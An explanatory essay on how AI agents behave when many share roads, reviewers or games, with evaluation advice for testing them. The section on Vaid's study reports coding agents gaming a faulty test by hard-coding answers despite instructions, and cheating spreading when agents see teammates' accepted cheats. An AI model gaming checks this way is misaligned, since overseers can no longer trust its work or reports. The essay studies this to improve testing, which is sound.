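On the first day, all 40 agents chose road 1, which is faster when empty. The trip took 140 minutes, while a single car on road 2 would have needed 41. If everyone had then switched, road 2 would have taken 80 minutes, and they would all have had a reason to switch back to the now empty road 1.

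Only some agents moved. After six days of adjustment, 15 were on road 1 and 25 on road 2, and both roads took 65 minutes. No agent could save time by switching, since a 16th car on road 1 would take 68 minutes and a 26th on road 2 would take 66. The agents stayed on those roads for the rest of the experiment.

The prompt did much to help the agents settle. It told them to be reluctant to change their habits, so some switched while others stayed, as happens in regret matching when agents have a chance of repeating their last action. In a second experiment, 40 agents chose when to leave for work along a road with a bottleneck. They settled more slowly or not at all when the prompt left out the instruction about habits. When it left out a reminder that the others were adjusting too, they kept leaving earlier to avoid the traffic and met it again. Liu and colleagues give no figures for these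 variations, but the results suggest that the agents would not have settled so well without such instructions.

Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, let the language model decide more. Each agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.1, represented all the travelers between two places and set the share who would take each road. Sun and Li tested two prompting methods on three road networks, and in five of the six tests, traffic was still swinging widely after 50 days. They also describe an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in which language-model travelers never stopped switching between two identical roads.

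The smallest of the three networks has only one starting point and one destination, so a single agent decided for all travelers. The swings there came from that agent overreacting to traffic its own last decision had caused. Many identical agents reading the same report could produce the same swings, but the experiment doesn't test that directly.

Sun and Li's solution was to let the model name the roads it wanted to use more and have ordinary code make the change. On day t, counting from 0, the code multiplies the share of every other road by 1 − η and gives the remainder to the named roads, with

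η = 1/(3 + t)

If traffic is evenly split between two roads and the model picks the second road, the first road's share falls to 33% if this happens on day 0, but only to about 48% if it happens on day 27. With this rule, traffic settled near equilibrium within about ten days on all three networks.

Shrinking steps make the system slow to adjust when conditions change. Suppose a flood makes one road very slow on day 200, and the model names only the other roads from then on. The share of travelers on the flooded road would take about 200 days to fall by half. A real system would need to detect such changes and take larger steps again.

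### A fleet in a blackout

A company that runs many cars can divide them between roads centrally, so it doesn't have to wait for them to learn. But its cars may also share a resource that no single car could exhaust, such as the attention of the staff who help them.

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes how the company's driverless taxis responded. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived in a short time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

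The company had introduced these checks early on, when it was being especially careful, and they had worked in smaller outages. A made-up example can show how a larger fleet and a larger outage could make them fail. Suppose 1,000 cars share ten staff members, who can each answer two requests a minute, for a combined 20 a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a request every two hours, which comes to about 8 a minute across the fleet, so delays are short.

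In a blackout, each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes, so the fleet starts by sending 50 a minute. The queue grows until so many cars have stopped that the rest send only 20 requests a minute. By then 400 cars are moving and 600 are waiting, each for about half an hour. A car alone on the road would get its answer in 30 seconds. Neither a test of one car in a blackout nor a record of the whole fleet on a normal day would reveal these delays.

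Requests rise so sharply because the cars all need help for the same reason. On a normal day, one car's question is unrelated to another's, so the company can plan for the average. To prevent a queue in the blackout, it would need 25 people on duty, about six times as many as on a normal day. Ten people could handle the requests if each car asked only once every 50 minutes.

Waymo chose to reduce the need for checks. It said it was giving its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This removes the bottleneck but leaves more decisions to the software. If the software misjudges some kind of dark junction, every car in the fleet can make the same mistake, and staff will have fewer chances to catch it.

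The account doesn't include how many requests the cars made, how long they waited or how many of them blocked traffic. According to it, the main causes of the gridlock were the size of the outage and the number of dark signals, and conditions were bad enough that the city advised residents to stay home. The Waymo cars made the congestion worse, but we can't tell by how much from these facts.

### The jam of July 4, 2026

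A second incident in San Francisco is harder to interpret. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them. One resident described sitting in traffic for two hours.

A large crowd leaving at the same time can cause a jam without any driverless cars. The driverless cars may then have made this jam worse, since a car with an empty battery blocks a lane, delaying other cars and draining their batteries too. The cars may also have stopped for separate reasons. At least two Waymo cars drove over lit fireworks that weekend, and one caught fire, but those accidents seem to be failures to avoid a hazard rather than failures to coordinate. Records of each car's location and charge during the evening could show whether the cars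 caused the jam or stopped because of it.

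## How should an agent be tested before it acts among many others?

A test that runs an agent alone, or against opponents that never change, measures how well it does in that one setting. The score can't show what happens when many people adopt the same agent, when rivals learn its habits, or when the agent starts to copy what others do.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied copying among coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Honest agents either reported the fault or submitted correct code that failed the test, while cheating agents wrote code to produce the answer needed to pass.

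When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code submissions and see whether each one was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% also cheated.

Part of that increase came from the instructions, from which team agents also learned that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When single agents had this information and an empty record, 44% of them cheated. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the rate from 44% to 96%, so seeing a teammate's cheat had a large additional effect.

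Testing without teammates would also have ranked some models wrongly. GPT-4.1 cheated less often than GPT-5.6 Terra when they could see no accepted cheat (9% against 17%), but more often when they could see one (86% against 58%). Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, from 11% to 30% in three rounds, although their record had no labels. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often one would appear in a real team.

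### Change who else is present

The maker of a driverless car can't know whether its cars will be a few among human drivers or most of the traffic. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) use this example to explain why an agent needs to be tested with different mixes of partners. Melting Pot is a set of 21 simulated worlds, each for 2 to 16 players. Agents may train in these worlds, but some of their partners in the test are new to them.

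| Who is present | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|
| One new agent among incumbents | Whether it can follow conventions it didn't help to form |
| One incumbent among new agents | Whether people who keep the old agent lose out |
| Only copies of the new agent | Whether copies collide, crowd together or all expect someone else to do a job |
| A mixture that includes people | How people adapt, and who bears the costs |

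Many agents in Melting Pot did well with their training partners and badly with strangers. In one game, a stag hunt, cooperation is rewarded only if the partner cooperates too. Some agents trained to maximize the group's total reward did as well as selfish ones in training, but scored closer to random play with strangers. They had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative partners could exploit them.

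Tests with copies also showed that each agent in one group had learned a single role and relied on others to fill the rest. In a chemistry game that rewards dividing up the work, the group did well together, but a team of copies of one member did badly.

Those agents are from 2021, but a later contest for language-model agents had a similar problem. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that several participants' agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones used in the final. A tester should therefore keep some partners secret from the developers.

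An agent should also be tested with partners from separate runs of the same method. Hayler and colleagues had language models write programs that controlled both players in a coordination game. The two halves of one program worked together better than halves taken from separately written programs.

### Raise the adoption share

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured results at several adoption shares in groups that included people. Each day, 20 travelers chose between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of travelers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. A daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before and warned that many drivers were expected to switch to it. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning.

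| Agents among the 20 travelers | People's average trip (minutes) | Agents' average trip | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

The agents expected others to follow the tip, so they stayed on the crowded road. People learned to take the road that the agents left almost empty. With ten agents, the average trip time across everyone was still the same as for people alone, but the agents' trips were already nine minutes longer than the people's. A tester therefore needs to plot the results for both the agent and the whole group at each adoption share.

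This curve is for one model and one message. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the recommended road more, but it raised their average trip time by only 3 to 5 minutes. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road even without the warning when it used its default reasoning setting. The groups with no people played separately from the others, so comparisons between rows are less certain than comparisons within a row.

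The size of the group matters as well as the share. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies for a game in which players harvest a shared resource that grows back. In groups of four, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies preserved the resource well, whatever the mix of selfish and cooperative instructions. In groups of 64, they reached only half the possible welfare even when every player had cooperative instructions.

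An agent's behavior in a small group is a poor guide to its behavior in a large one, partly because the effect of group size is hard to predict. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the effect is nonlinear and differs between models. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the majority's influence was usually at least as strong in larger groups as in smaller ones, but *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which it weakened as groups grew.

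### Let the others respond

Other parties may respond to an agent within seconds, as drivers do, and a test that omits these responses can rank agents wrongly. In nuPlan-R, the ranking of driving planners changed when the simulated traffic responded differently.

Other users may also respond over months by replacing their agents. Willis and colleagues simulated this with 512 users, who sometimes copied the model and instructions of someone whose agent had earned more. In one game, each player could keep 1 unit or pay it into a fund that doubled the money and divided it equally among the group. After many rounds of copying, groups of four achieved 65% of the possible welfare, while groups of 64 achieved only 4%.

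Part of the reason is that a player gets back half of what it contributes in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Selfish agents therefore have a larger advantage over the cooperators around them in the larger group, and more users copy the selfish agents. The agents could do well in a test with today's mix of users but badly with the mix that later develops.

### Change the timing

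The tester should run the same task with turns, with simultaneous moves, and with delays. Each version should allow the same number of actions, which may not have been the case in DPBench.

An agent should be tested with the delays that the real system has when it is busy, because delays can turn a turn-based game into a simultaneous one. Suppose two robots set off toward a doorway up to 5 seconds apart, with every gap equally likely, and each sees the other's start only after a delay. The second robot has to choose without seeing the first start in 10% of meetings if the delay is half a second, and in 40% if it is 2 seconds.

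### Score forecasts separately

An agent can get a good result from a bad forecast, and vice versa. To judge the forecast separately from the result, the tester can ask the agent, before it chooses, for the probability of each action the others might take.

If the partner in the doorway example goes 30% of the time, the average score is 0.3 for waiting and −1.6 for going. Going is better only if the partner goes less than about 15% of the time.

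| Forecast that the partner goes | Agent's choice | Average payoff | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Waits | 0.3 | Nothing |
| 10% | Waits | 0.3 | Forecast and plan, but the errors cancel |
| 10% | Goes | −1.6 | Forecast |
| 30% | Goes | −1.6 | Plan |

Many people in the road experiment found the faster road, apparently by keeping to choices that had worked, even though people misjudged the share of agents in their group. When agents made up 25%, 50% and 75% of the group, people estimated 63%, 67% and 69%.

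In one run with 50 agents, 89% of the agents' explanations mentioned other drivers switching roads or crowding one, although few agents actually switched. Scoring the agents' forecasts against what the others did would have exposed this mistake within a few rounds. Some test runs should not ask for forecasts, because asking can change how an agent plays.

### Use simple baselines and trained opponents

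Random choice is a useful baseline because it takes little compute and is sometimes hard to beat. On the two roads, 50 travelers who each tossed a coin would average 60.8 minutes. GPT-5.4 mini's best result with any of the four messages was 64 minutes, which is better than 96 but worse than tossing coins.

The tester should also train an opponent solely to exploit the agent. In two-player Diplomacy, such an opponent usually beat DORA, although leading human players had not. The agent has to stay fixed while the opponent learns, and the tester should record how much the opponent gains compared with ordinary play.

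An agent may still be exploitable even if an opponent trained to exploit it fails. Leibo and colleagues trained exploiters for up to a billion steps on the test scenarios themselves, but ordinary agents sometimes scored higher. In some games the opponents were too strong for an untrained exploiter to learn from, and in others the exploiters' selfishness ruined the cooperation they needed. A tester should therefore try several training methods and start some exploiters from a copy of the agent.

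People can find a weakness without special training. In the groups with 15 agents, 30 of the 40 people took the recommended road at least 90% of the time, compared with 9 of 120 in groups without agents.

### Overload whatever the agents share

Agents may share a road, a website, a computing service or the people who review their decisions. Willis and colleagues cite AI companies' crawlers, which took down some small code-hosting sites while competing to download training data. The Waymo blackout showed that human help can run out too.

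Delays can grow suddenly as demand approaches capacity. Suppose a reviewer handles an average of 20 requests an hour, and both the arrivals and the handling times vary at random. Under the standard formula for such a queue, the average time from request to answer is

1 / (20 − r) hours

where r is the number of requests per hour. That is 6 minutes for 10 requests, 30 minutes for 18 and an hour for 19. At 20 or more, the queue keeps growing. The test should raise demand past this point and make many agents ask at once, as they would in an emergency. It should also include some requests that reviewers ought to refuse, to see whether they approve more of them under pressure.

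Even good reviewing may not stop a problem from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated too.

### Why a single rating can mislead

Suppose agent A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. If each plays the others equally often, all three win half their games and get the same rating. Equal ratings predict an even contest between any two of them, which is wrong for every pair.

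Adding copies of an agent distorts the ranking further. If two more copies of B join and every agent plays every other equally often, A wins 70% of its games, each B wins 50%, and C wins 30%. A now ranks first and C last, even though C still beats A 90% of the time. A developer could raise A's rating just by entering more copies of an agent that A beats.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that copies can affect ratings under Elo, the system used in chess. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes Nash averaging, which avoids this problem by rating agents on how they do in an equilibrium of the contest between them. Such ratings covered only two-player zero-sum games until *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for any number of players, based on coarse correlated equilibria.

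Empirical game-theoretic analysis replaces the rating with a table of payoffs. The analyst picks a few strategies, simulates every combination of them many times, and records each player's average payoff. The analyst looks for equilibria in the table as if it were the whole game. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey, gives the example of an auction with three players and three bidding rules, which needs 3³ = 27 entries. A game with seven players and five agents to choose from needs 78,125 entries, or 330 if only the number of players using each agent matters.

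Even two entries can be informative. In the one-against-six Diplomacy matches, a lone DORA among SearchBots and a lone SearchBot among DORAs both scored less than an equal share. A player would therefore score higher by using the same agent as everyone else, whichever of the two that is.

The results depend on which strategies the analyst includes. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) repeated its analysis with some strategies left out and found that the results changed most in games with many cycles. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys a method of the same name that adds strategies to the table gradually. The method finds an equilibrium among the current strategies, trains a best response to it, adds that response to the table and repeats.

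### Agent Island and CivBench

In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven language models play a game like the television show *Survivor*. In each of five rounds, they talk in pairs, make speeches and secretly vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two.

Murphy gives each model i a skill λᵢ and assumes that its chance of winning is its share of the total skill in the game:

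P(i wins) = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

Over 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, and GPT-5.2 came second with 3.10. GPT-5.5 should win 48% of the time against six opponents with a skill of 1, but only 23% of the time against six as good as GPT-5.2.

The formula assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. Murphy found evidence against this, since models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer. Player names were anonymous, so the models may have recognized a familiar style or judged arguments in similar ways. The effect was largest for OpenAI's 11 models, so a pool with fewer of them might give different ratings. This preference is less likely to explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, because both are from OpenAI.

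*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in eight-player games of the strategy game *Civilization V*. The models set overall strategy and the game's built-in AI carried it out. A win or loss after hundreds of turns gives little information, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate at each turn every player's chance of winning the game. They combined these estimates into a standing for each game and then into an Elo-style rating.

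They set the built-in AI's own strategy at 1500. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated R_A does better than one rated R_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A baseline that chose technologies and policies at random scored 1339, so the built-in AI should do better than it about 72% of the time. All the language models beat this baseline, but the best scored 1503, no better than the built-in AI.

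Scoring every turn gives more information per game, but it rewards players for looking likely to win. In about a quarter of the games used for the estimates, the eventual winner was not the player with the highest standing, and Chen and colleagues had to correct for this. Ratings also took 20 to 60 games to settle, and one version of Qwen-3.5 fell from about 1550 to about 1425. Chen and colleagues describe the ratings as relative to the opponents in the pool, so they don't predict how a model would do among eight copies of itself.

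### How many clean runs are enough?

An agent that never fails in 20 runs may still fail often. The simplest formula for a margin of error gives zero when there are no failures, which is clearly wrong. The Wilson interval, which Vaid uses, avoids this. Its upper limit is

[p + z²/2n + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of runs, p is the share that failed, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With no failures, this simplifies to z²/(n + z²).

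| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate in the interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16% |
| 84 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 380 | 1% |
| 3,838 | 0.1% |

The 84 cases in which Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test are compatible with a cheating rate of up to 4.4%. Even a bound of 1% may not be enough, because an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still fail 100 times a day.

The formula assumes that results are independent, but agents in the same run affect each other. Suppose 20 groups of 20 agents are tested and no agent fails. If all 400 results were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be just under 1%. With a correlation of 0.2 between agents in the same group, the 400 results provide only as much information as about 83 independent ones, and the limit rises to 4.4%. Ezaki and colleagues dealt with this problem by analyzing eight blocks of groups instead of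 treating all 480 seats as separate results.

### Cost and simulated crowds

A CivBench game costs about $34 in model fees. At that price, running 380 games for each combination of five adoption shares and three kinds of timing would cost about $195,000. A tester could start with 20 games per combination, for about $10,000, and then spend most of the budget on the combinations that look worst or would do the most damage.

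Willis and colleagues had each model write its strategy as a program, so they could simulate hundreds of players without calling the model again. Developers can also read the program before they release it. But a fixed program can't change its strategy in situations it wasn't written to handle, so the results may not apply to agents that reason before every move.

Simulated crowds are more trustworthy when they represent agents than when they represent people. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* points out that a language model with the same prompt behaves the same when it is measured as it does in a population, while people may behave differently outside the laboratory. But in practice, an agent's prompt changes as it sees what others have done, as Vaid's experiments show.

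The road experiment shows how misleading simulated people can be. Twenty GPT agents averaged 96 minutes with the warning, while twenty people averaged 62. Even a model that accurately predicted how people behave among themselves would have been wrong about the mixed groups, because people adapted when 15 agents joined. If they had kept their earlier habits, the average trip would have taken about 80 minutes or more, but it took 71.

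### Release in stages

Only real use can show how quickly an agent spreads, how competitors respond and what people learn over months. Developers can limit any damage by releasing the agent to a small share of users first, then raising that share in steps.

Tests need to compare whole markets or cities at each step, not just users within one. When five of the 20 travelers were agents, people and agents had equally long trips, so a comparison within the group would have found no problem. But when all 20 were agents, the average trip took 34 minutes longer than in a group of people. For advertising platforms, Yang and colleagues add that a new bidding algorithm should help its own users without making things worse for advertisers who keep the old one.

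Monitoring should cover the share of people who use the agent, forecast errors, waiting times, outcomes for people who don't use the agent, and how often agents make the same choice at once. Developers should decide in advance which results would make them stop, and check that they can withdraw the agent.

Catching problems quickly matters because they become harder to reverse once other agents have copied them. In Vaid's experiments, 82% of agents cheated after a teammate's warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it did not. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.
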